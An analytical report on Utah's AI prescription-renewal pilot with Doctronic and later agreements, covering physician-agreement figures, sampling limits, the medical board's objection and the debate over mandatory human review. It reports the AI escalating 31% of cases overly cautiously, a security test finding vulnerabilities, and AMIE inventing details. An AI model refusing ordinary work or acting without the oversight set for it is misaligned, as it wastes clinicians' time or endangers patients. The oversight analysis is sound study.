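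When the state announced the pilot in January 2026, Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the underlying law, said it reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device", according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. That principle fits the first phase much better than the third, in which at least nine in ten renewals could go out without a doctor checking them later.

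Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported the first threshold in January as 250 prescriptions in each medication class, but the signed text sets it at 250 patients in total, little more than one patient per drug on the list. The office has since changed the rule, and its FAQ now requires 250 filled prescriptions within a medication group before that group can advance. The office must still approve the move.

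The new rule is a clear improvement, but a lot depends on how the office defines a group. The drug list has nine classes. If each class is a group, physicians would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group had advanced. The cardiovascular class alone contains about 40 drugs, including several widely used statins. It could reach 250 reviews with hardly any spironolactone renewals among them, and spironolactone would then advance with the rest of the class.

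The signed agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure the company must reach. The office has to decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

### Where the pilot stands

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed the pilot in phase 1. In July, the company expected to drop prior physician review soon. But in October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a physician approving every recommendation before it reached the pharmacy.

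The agreement's twelve-month term ended in October 2026. The office can extend it, but according to the FAQ, extension is not automatic. The state does not appear to have announced an extension or a second phase by early December. Phase 1 is therefore the last confirmed stage, and it is unclear whether Doctronic's permission is still in force.

### The results from May 2026

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results Utah published after five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

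The percentages are easier to interpret as counts per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Escalated | 193 | 87 | 280 |

The AI and the physicians agreed in 848 cases, or about 85%. If "overly cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the drug, physicians thought a renewal was fine in 742 cases, and a program that approved everything would have matched them 74% of the time. The AI clearly did better than that, though by less than one might expect from the 91% figure.

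On the same assumption, physicians thought 258 requests needed something more than a renewal. The AI escalated 193 of these, or three-quarters, and recommended renewal for the other 65. In phase 2, those 65 renewals would have reached the pharmacy before any physician saw them. In phase 3, a physician would probably never see most of them.

Those 65 renewals were not necessarily harmful. The disagreements reported on the office's status page in the first months ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities under hostile use, though the office judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely. Still, the physicians usually objected because information was missing, and a missing potassium result could make a renewal dangerous for a patient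 on spironolactone.

The 87 unnecessary escalations don't endanger patients directly, but they take up physicians' time. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it. Doctronic may be under more pressure to reduce it. According to the FAQ, the agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but Becker's reported a price of $4 per renewal, and a physician's time on an escalated case presumably costs more than that.

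### What agreement measures

Agreement measures whether a physician would make the same decision from the information the AI collected. If the AI never asked about salt substitutes, many of which contain potassium, a physician reading its summary may not think of them either, and could agree to a renewal that is wrong. Physicians who see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view are also primed to accept it, much like the second nurse in a double-check.

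Most physicians in the earlier experiment missed each error in the AI-drafted replies they were editing. If Doctronic's reviewers likewise noticed only a third of the renewals that needed more information, the true share of such renewals would be 27% rather than 9%. That figure is probably too high, since the reviewers know they are testing a new system and some of their objections may be unnecessary. But the pilot's agreement rate can't rule it out.

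Physicians also disagree among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is one of the more encouraging results because it suggests that 91% may be close to the highest rate any system could reach on this measure. The evidence would be stronger if the physicians had interviewed the patients or seen their full records, since two doctors reading the same incomplete history can agree for the same wrong reason.

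An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally. An unnecessary renewal of an allergy tablet lowers the rate as much as a dangerous renewal of a blood thinner. The office partly corrects for this by requiring a risk rating for each disagreement, but errors that both the physician and the AI miss are never rated.

Patients' health would be a better test, but the office has little data on it so far. It has postponed most measures of benefit until later phases, and the agreement requires Doctronic to report harm only if the company becomes aware of it. If a patient with a 90-day supply falls ill weeks later and goes to a hospital that has never heard of Doctronic, the company may not find out. The state has started an independent evaluation, which should at least show whether the company's figures are accurate.

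Doctronic's earlier study was a poor predictor of the pilot's results. In its proposal to the state, the company cited 500 urgent-care cases in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Agreement on renewals in the pilot was lower, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ.

### What the reviews could detect

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000 renewals. At a rate of 1.2%, they would still see 250 clean cases in a row about 5% of the time (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). If physicians notice only one serious error in three, the limit rises to about 3.6%.

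The state would learn much more from the second phase. If there were no serious errors among the 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. But 1,000 of those patients would receive their renewals before a physician had checked them. This may often be acceptable for renewals. A mistaken 90-day supply does most of its harm over weeks, so a physician who reviews it the next day can usually still phone the patient. There would be much less time to correct the potassium agent's message about a new dose.

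Sampling in the third phase is good at measuring common errors. If 9% of 10,000 renewals lacked needed information, a 5% sample (500 renewals) would include about 45 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Sampling is much worse at finding rare errors, such as the 10 harmful renewals in 10,000 that the table assumes.

| Share of renewals reviewed | Chance that the sample includes none of the 10 | Chance that reviewers find none, if they catch a third of those they see | Harmful renewals needed for a 95% chance of sampling at least one |
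|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 85% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 71% | 29 |

Even when the sample includes a harmful renewal, the patient has already received the drug. At a 5% sampling rate, the state should expect dozens of harmful renewals before it can be fairly sure of having sampled one. It would have to learn of most of the others from complaints, pharmacists' reports and hospital records. The agreement also provides for an automated system that monitors every conversation and might find some of them, but the reported results don't include the share it catches.

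### Access to the patient's record

Physicians can't check a laboratory result that nobody has retrieved. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) discusses whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's health record. It describes Surescripts as a record of filled prescriptions, whereas a full health record can show test results, blood pressure, new diagnoses and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The memorandum acknowledges that this information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

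The office considered three options. The first and strictest would let the AI renew a drug only if Doctronic retrieved the record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. The second would have Doctronic recommend one or the other, and a patient who declined would only have to give a reason. The third was to change nothing. The office recommended the second, largely because the first could exclude patients without a regular doctor. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah don't have one.

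The memorandum also points out that ordinary care often falls short of the strict standard. Doctors covering for a colleague may approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal consultation. But the office acknowledges that a local pharmacist may know the patient, and that a text conversation doesn't replace that knowledge.

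The office's other main argument is less convincing. It reasons that the drug list excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet spironolactone is on the list, and doctors normally monitor potassium and kidney function in patients who take it. The office also cites the physician's review of every renewal, a safeguard that Utah plans to withdraw.

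For some drugs, the memorandum proposes much stronger checks. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician after about 90 days, and need current laboratory values on file before a refill is released. Chlorthalidone, another diuretic, would require a recent blood test of potassium and kidney function. The same requirement would make sense for spironolactone, but the memorandum doesn't propose it. Such a rule would protect patients in all three phases because software can enforce it on every renewal.

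### The medical board's objection

In a letter to the office on 20 April, signed by eleven members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The members objected that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works at every refill, because patients can otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

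The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the division and the AI office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. They considered it already safe and at the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every decision. They also complained that the board had agreed on its letter outside a public meeting. The board unanimously ratified the letter at a public meeting on 21 May, although some of the members present had not signed it.

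The state's answer was reasonable for phase 1, because when a physician decides every renewal, the immediate danger is mainly that the physician reviews it badly. The answer is weaker on the board's objection to the later phases. The letter promises that the AI must prove safe before each phase begins, but the signed agreement doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so the state still has to decide.

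The board did gain influence. It now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals. The office also removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, from Doctronic's list.

### Accountability and widening scope

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who is also on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers, published a critique in *JAMA Health Forum*. TechTarget reports that she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

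The agreement leaves injured patients free to seek any legal remedy from Doctronic. But it shields a clinician from certain disciplinary action if the clinician's only role is to be the named prescriber on an AI renewal. In phases 2 and 3, a prescription could therefore go out under the name of a physician who had not yet seen the case.

Doctronic's terms of service added to the confusion. The office's memorandum quotes a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and describes a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. According to the FAQ, companies now may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry insurance that covers the AI or self-insure. These changes address much of Mello's first concern,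 though a court would still have to divide responsibility between the company and the named physician.

Her concern about scope is harder to resolve. Doctronic promises in its proposal to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, so the system in phase 3 may differ from the one physicians checked in phase 1. The agreement does not require the count of reviewed patients to restart after a major update. As with the mammography software, a new version may well be better, but the earlier reviews would be weaker evidence about it.

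The state's programme has also widened. The slides for the medical board mention about 40 new proposals, and in October the state announced a pilot in which an AI starts treatment.

### Nolla Health and the later agreements

Nolla Health's app assesses acne from photographs of the face and can issue a first prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the pilot covers eight medicines, all applied to the skin. The pilot excludes minors, pregnant or breastfeeding patients and people with severe acne.

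The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that two physicians must review every prescription in the first phase. To advance, the AI must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops, which means it must block or escalate every patient the rules exclude. The same announcement covered August AI, which refills medicines for stable chronic conditions, and Expect Fitness, whose AI plans pelvic floor therapy. The Utah Department of Commerce published the terms of an earlier agreement with Legion Health, which covers psychiatric medicines. Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?* gives August AI's review stages.

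| Company | Review before action | Review after action | Sampled review | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% monthly | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| August AI | 250 refills | Next 1,000 refills | At least 5% of each medication class | Benchmarks in its agreement |
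| Nolla Health | 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% monthly | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

Doctronic's 91% would fall below both Legion's and Nolla's thresholds, if the companies count disagreements in the same way. A fixed threshold makes it harder for a company or an office under pressure to declare a disappointing result good enough. But with only 100 prescriptions, an AI that physicians would agree with 92% of the time in the long run would have about an 18% chance of reaching 95%.

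The rule on hard stops is better because it separates dangerous mistakes from disagreements over which of two creams to use. Testing it also requires enough patients who should trigger a hard stop. If only ten of the first 100 patients should have triggered one and the AI caught all ten, it could still miss as many as 26% of these patients in the long run, at 95% confidence. Nolla could test the rules more thoroughly with simulated patients before relying on them.

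Two physicians may catch more errors, provided they work independently and don't see the AI's choice first. Nolla was also the first company to meet the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. According to the FAQ, after a severe adverse event a company must notify regulators within 24 hours, and physicians must again check every prescription.

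The office's stated principle is to demand more evidence where harm would be greater and harder to undo, but the thresholds don't yet follow it consistently. Nolla's acne creams, which mostly risk redness, dryness and peeling, have a 95% threshold. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners that can cause fatal bleeding, but neither its signed agreement nor the changes the office has listed since then include a numerical threshold.

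## Would patients be better off without a mandatory review?

Utah plans to end advance review of AI prescriptions once early results look good enough. Some critics go further and argue that mandatory review can harm patients. They say that a doctor who can overrule an accurate system will sometimes replace a right decision with a wrong one, and that clinicians' time is too scarce to spend on checking software while other patients get no care.

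### The argument from accuracy

In August 2026, *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They expect AI alone to provide better care than doctors, including doctors who use AI, in five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They disagree with the American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians, which both hold that AI should support doctors' decisions.

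Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports two comparisons of AI and physicians. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians, given 302 of those cases, did so in 15.9%. A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as doctors and at lower cost, though the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Models have improved since then, so AI alone would probably do better today.

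The example closest to the potassium agent is a 2023 randomised trial in type 2 diabetes. Patients reached their optimal insulin dose in a median of 15 days when a voice-based AI adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. The trial involved treatment decisions, but it provides more evidence about delay than about accuracy.

A doctor checking the AI could still do better than the AI alone, so the essay also claims that adding a doctor makes results worse once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone. The first reason it gives is that people, especially experts, tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. The second is that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill they would need to correct it. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors' corrections are more likely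 to introduce errors than to remove them.

Two authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He may be right about what patients want, but his reply doesn't address the argument about accuracy.

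### What happens when people and AI work together

The essay's second claim rests mainly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI to either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. It measured the gap as Hedges' g, roughly the difference in average scores divided by how widely the scores vary.

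| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone, all experiments | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against AI alone, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Team against people alone, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

One experiment in the set shows both patterns. The AI alone was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. The AI was also right 73% of the time when classifying birds, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement, whereas people who are worse than the AI don't.

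Clinical studies support the same conclusion, though less strongly. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, found that AI helped clinicians, but the team rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two randomised trials in which doctors improved with AI but did not clearly beat AI alone. If the team only matches the AI, review wastes time but doesn't make care less accurate, so these two trials don't establish the essay's claim that review makes care worse.

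*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) provides some of the best evidence for critics of mandatory review. The study tested 101 US generalist physicians on cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Access to an AI model improved the physicians' plans, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. The physicians often left out good recommendations from the AI. If they had included everything it suggested, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI.

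### How a reviewer can add errors

Review lowers accuracy if the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. If the AI's error rate is *e*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *w* of its correct decisions, the error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. The table applies this formula to 10,000 dose decisions by the potassium agent, using a catch rate of one third, about the rate in two of the earlier experiments, and an assumed wrongful override rate of 1%.

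| AI's error rate | Errors without review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,200 | 400 | 88 | 888 |
| 2% | 200 | 67 | 98 | 231 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3 | 100 | 107 |

The same reviewer helps with the weakest agent but does harm with the other two. At an error rate of 2%, review breaks even when the reviewer wrongly overrides about 0.7% of correct decisions. At Emanuel's error rate of 0.1%, it breaks even at about one in 3,000 correct decisions, and busy clinicians are unlikely to stay below that.

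In practice, doctors can exceed these limits by a wide margin. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the doctors avoided 31 of the AI's 92 errors but were wrong in 67 cases where the AI was right, so they finished with 128 errors. They wrongly rejected about 10% of the AI's correct answers, roughly twice the break-even rate of about 5%. They still made far fewer errors than the 215 they made without the AI.

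In 61 of the 67 cases, the doctor had given a wrong answer before seeing the AI's and did not switch to the right one. A clinician opening a held order hasn't committed to an answer, so may wrongly override the agent less often. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* also found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. Asking clinicians to choose a dose before they see the agent's could lead them to keep more of their own errors.

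*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* comes closer to mandatory review, since a physician had to approve each of AMIE's 60 simulated cases. The approval step seems to have made the diagnoses worse overall. Independent physicians judged that the reviewers' edits improved the diagnoses in four cases and worsened them in 13. The edits harmed the treatment plans less, and the reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented.

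### What the experiments leave out

Most of this evidence concerns diagnosis. Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* and found that most of the evidence was about diagnostic interpretation, with fewer studies of treatment decisions or administrative workflows. A written case also gives the AI the right patient's facts on one page. The potassium agent has to find those facts in a live record, where it can open the wrong chart, use last year's kidney test or report an order it never placed. An AI's score on written cases doesn't reflect such errors, so its error rate in a live record is probably higher.

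An AI can also make unsafe decisions on the way to a correct diagnosis. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), the clinical reference ratings classed 23.5% of the AI's decisions as potentially unsafe, including some in cases where the final diagnosis was right. The percentage is uncertain because the clinicians agreed with each other less about harm than about anything else they rated. The study also partly supports the critics, because corrections worked only if they had clinical content, and the corrected runs could contain new risks.

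Evidence from real clinics is thinner and more mixed. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care in which AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites a prospective study in which clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than a conversational AI's. In the paper's own small test, nine primary care physicians revised their plans after seeing an AI's suggestions. They mostly added useful steps and made very few harmful edits, and one physician rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test.

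Emanuel concedes that few of the studies took place in real clinical situations. He attributes this partly to a lack of rules on liability, regulation and payment, which makes it hard to test AI alone on patients. This is a fair reason to run trials, but it does not justify dropping review before the results are in.

The experiments also rarely test review in the form a hospital would require. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, physicians wrote their own plans and could consult the AI in a chat. Those who used it averaged 1.8 exchanges, and a physician who ignored it lost its help. When an AI's order is held for review, a physician who signs it unchanged gets exactly what the AI proposed. This makes wrong overrides less likely, but it also makes errors easier to approve.

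People may also get better at reviewing. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the experiments in the meta-analysis did little to help participants learn to work with the AI. Chanda and colleagues, for example, never told the doctors in their study whether the AI had been right. A clinician who sees the same agent's work every day, and hears how the patients did, could learn where the agent tends to fail.

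### Rare, severe errors

The override table counts every error equally, but some errors do far more harm than others. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer removes 67 errors and adds 98. Review still reduces overall harm if the average error removed is at least 1.5 times as harmful as the average error added. That seems easy to satisfy if an added error is an unnecessary phone call and a removed one is a fatal potassium level. At 0.1%, the errors removed would have to be 30 times as harmful, which is possible for some drugs but can't be assumed.

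The doctor's error is not always less harmful than the agent's. A doctor who mistakenly rejects the agent's lower dose of spironolactone leaves a patient with high potassium on the full dose. A clinic therefore has to look at what its reviewers do when they disagree with the agent. If the reviewer is wrong, postponing the change for an hour to phone the patient does much less damage than cancelling it.

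Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI recommendations, though the true share may be lower because the automated grader was strict about anything left unstated. If an agent never proposes a needed test, there is no order for anyone to review. Review before the dose change might prevent a dangerous dose but still miss most severe errors, unless the clinician also checks for omissions before the task closes.

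### The argument from access and delay

Mandatory review could leave patients worse off, even if it makes each decision safer, by limiting how many patients get a decision at all. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician who also works for the AI care company Counsel Health, argues in the Los Angeles Times that cost and doctor shortages leave many Americans choosing between AI and nothing. He describes patients who run out of essential medicines and can't get refills, and says only 1% of people with heart failure receive the recommended drugs. He still wants AI to be regulated, and calls for independent evidence of safety and for security testing before a system is deployed.

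Wu and colleagues estimated that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, compared with 2.9% for the best AI model and 24.6% for the worst.

Suppose an agent's decisions could cause severe harm in 10% of cases, and review catches a third of those, which lowers the rate to 6.7%. If reviewers can't get to every patient, the overall rate returns to 10% once about 11 in 100 patients go without care. Beyond that point, more patients would come to harm with mandatory review than without it. The calculation ignores cases where reviewers wrongly override the agent, which would lower the 11-in-100 threshold.

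The argument is weak because it assumes that patients would otherwise get no answer. The patients in the cases already had a primary care doctor, who had asked a specialist for advice. The potassium patient also has a clinic and a recent blood test. For such patients, the realistic alternative to unreviewed AI is a slower answer from a person. A slower answer can be harmful, but much less so than no answer. In the Philadelphia trial of a hard stop, some patients waited up to three days for a drug they needed.

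The argument against mandatory review is stronger where doctors are scarce, but it doesn't justify leaving patients there without access to a person. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which discusses diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that human review should not be a luxury for well-resourced health systems. It calls for a way for patients and clinicians to request human review of the AI's output before anyone acts on it. Review on request takes far fewer hours than review of every case, though it depends on someone suspecting a mistake.

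### How many hours review takes

Suppose a large health system uses the agent to follow up 100,000 abnormal results a year, and one in five leads to a change of medicine. Those 20,000 results involve four consequential actions each, and the other 80,000 involve three each (the repeat test, the message and closing the task), for a total of 320,000 actions a year.

No good measurement exists of how long it takes to review an agent's live orders, so the estimate uses review times of two and four minutes. Chanda and colleagues expected their doctors to need 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, or one to two minutes each, and a real chart takes longer to read than an exam question. Participants in the Microsoft study who found an error needed about four minutes.

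| What clinicians review | Reviews a year | Hours at 2 minutes | Hours at 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every consequential action separately | 320,000 | 10,667 | 21,333 |
| Every case once | 100,000 | 3,333 | 6,667 |
| Only changes of medicine | 20,000 | 667 | 1,333 |

Clinicians would need 10,000 hours to do all this work by hand at six minutes a case. Reviewing every action separately could therefore take longer than working without the agent, although the second look at a chart should be quicker than the first. One two-minute review per case would still free about 6,700 hours. Requiring this wouldn't reduce access compared with today, but it would give up part of what the agent could add. The reviews would take 3,333 hours, equivalent to more than 13,000 fifteen-minute appointments.

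Limiting review to medication changes reduces review time to 667 hours, less than half of one full-time clinician's hours. This is the main reply to the access argument, which is persuasive against reviewing everything but much weaker against reviewing a few kinds of action. The Swedish mammography trial similarly avoided most second readings by using two readers only for the highest-risk images.

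Software can also help choose which cases a clinician reviews. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) proposes that a prescribing AI should decline to act when its confidence is low and escalate to a clinician according to the kind of uncertainty. But escalation also takes clinicians' time. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a virtual urgent care study in which the AI lacked the confidence to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, even though the complaints were simple. If the potassium agent escalated the same share of its cases and a clinician handled each in six minutes, escalation would take 2,100 hours, about three times as long as two-minute reviews of every medicine change.

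Fewer reviews don't guarantee shorter waits, since the delay depends mostly on whether someone is on duty to decide.

### When each side is right

Critics of mandatory review are right about a particular action if reviewers' wrong changes and the wait for review cause more harm than the errors reviewers correct would have caused. If they cause less harm, supporters are right. The answer can differ from one step of a workflow to the next.

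Whether mandatory review helps patients depends heavily on whether the clinician and the agent make different mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that people and AI make different errors, and that groups of several people and several AIs made the most reliable diagnoses, though the evidence comes only from written cases. A clinician who knows the patient or opens the original test result can catch the agent's mistakes, but one who reads only the agent's summary will tend to repeat them and may add others.

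The critics are probably right already about booking a repeat test on a date fixed by protocol, because the software will seldom be wrong and a person has little to add. But nobody has measured how often the agent errs in live records when making a change like halving the spironolactone dose, how often clinicians catch its errors, or how often they wrongly overrule it. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) proposes giving AI as much autonomy as the evidence and safeguards justify. On that principle, the dose change should wait for a clinician's decision until those rates are known, provided that a clinician is available to decide in time.

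## Which actions should wait for a person?

A dose change should wait for a clinician and a blood test scheduled by protocol probably doesn't need to, but most actions are harder to classify. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing frameworks don't clearly define how human oversight should change as clinical AI becomes more autonomous. Doctors, pharmacists, nurses and informatics researchers have begun to publish schemes that do. Their criteria overlap heavily, but the schemes differ on whether some everyday actions, such as ordering a test, should wait for a person.

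### The criteria

In nearly every scheme, the need for review depends partly on how badly a wrong action could hurt the patient. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026) lists treatments that an AI should not start, stop or substantially change by itself, including insulin, opioids, anticoagulants and chemotherapy.

Whether someone can undo the action in time is harder to judge. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) distinguishes whether an action can be reversed from whether the patient's care can still recover. Reopening a closed task takes one click, but does little for a patient whose potassium has been rising unnoticed for three weeks. A patient can't take back a swallowed tablet, but one wrong tablet may do little harm if a blood test follows the next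 day.

Liu and Liu call the remaining opportunity to correct an error the *recovery margin*. It depends on the patient's physical condition, on whether staff can test, reach and treat the patient in time, and on whether the record still contains reliable information. The same action can therefore be riskier in one place than another. A wrong dose on a Friday is more dangerous if the local laboratory is closed until Monday.

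*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* emphasises the delay between an action and its discovery. Its example is an agent that submits prior authorisation requests, where an error reaches an outside system before anyone looks at it. A long delay can matter as much as a high error rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent gets 2% of dose changes wrong and people correct half of those errors before they cause harm. That leaves 100 uncorrected errors in 10,000 changes. If the agent wrongly closes only 0.5% of tasks, but people notice just one in twenty of those errors in time, about 48 remain in 10,000. Closing tasks has a quarter of the error rate but still leaves about half as many uncorrected errors.

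Uncertainty varies from case to case. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues want the system to request any missing information about kidney function, allergies or recent laboratory results, and it may have to withhold a recommendation until it has that information. A potassium result with a comment about broken blood cells should lead to a repeat test before anyone considers the dose. A clinic can safely add reviews when uncertainty is high, but it can't safely drop a review that an action would otherwise need when uncertainty seems low, because an agent can be wrong even when it reports high confidence.

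The last criterion is whether later steps depend on the action. Liu and Liu describe a patient on warfarin who is travelling when a blood test is due. Under an approved protocol, the agent postpones the test briefly, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was in range and closes the outreach task. Each step may be defensible, but closing the task can remove the only reminder of the postponed test. They therefore suggest counting the consequential actions since a clinician last reassessed the patient. In the potassium example, the count reaches four if the clinician first looks after step 6.

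They also propose that a review can be required even when the agent has taken no action. If the deadline for the warfarin test is close and nobody has confirmed an appointment, the agent would lose permission to postpone the test again until a clinician had reassessed the patient.

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* also recommends human review of decisions that a biased algorithm could distort, such as who gets an early appointment. Hospitals would identify these decisions in advance from their own data, because single cases rarely reveal bias.

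Adding all the criteria into one risk score would be a mistake. Liu and Liu warn against letting a good value on one part of the recovery margin compensate for a dangerous value on another, and the same applies to these criteria. For example, the ease of reopening a task shouldn't offset the fact that nobody will think to do it.

### The A0 to A4 scale

Liu and Liu's scale, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) on 24 November 2026, has five levels. The last column shows how each level applies to the potassium agent.

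| Level | Name | What the agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Show the potassium result beside earlier results and kidney tests |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggest halving the spironolactone, leaving the clinician to write any order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the order, which takes effect only if a clinician authorises it for this patient |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Halve the dose itself if the case falls within limits the clinic has set |
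| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage the patient's potassium and heart drugs over months, adapting the plan as results arrive |

The level depends on who has authority to carry out the action and whether a person must authorise the particular case. Liu and Liu also describe how strongly the AI influences the decision, how far ahead its actions reach and whether its scope can adapt.

Between A1 and A2, the software starts preparing ready-to-execute actions. A clinician may then need only one click to approve them, and Liu and Liu require that approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

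The change from A2 to A3 matters most for mandatory review, because at A3 the agent can act without anyone authorising that case at the time. People may still set limits beforehand or check the results afterwards, so review after action, sampled review and escalation-only review would all count as A3. Utah's pilot is at A2 while physicians approve each renewal in advance. It would move to A3 in the second phase, when physicians would still look at every case, but afterwards. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also identifies the move to delegated execution as the critical transition.

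A workflow designated A2 can operate closer to A3 in practice. A clinician who signs twenty potassium cases without opening them has explicitly authorised each one but is hardly informed about any of them. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, similarly points out that a required signature documents a checkpoint but doesn't by itself demonstrate effective oversight.

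Liu and Liu classify a task and an action together, within the workflow where the agent performs them. This makes sense because the same action can serve very different tasks. An agent that sends a message might be reminding a patient of an appointment or telling them about a new dose.

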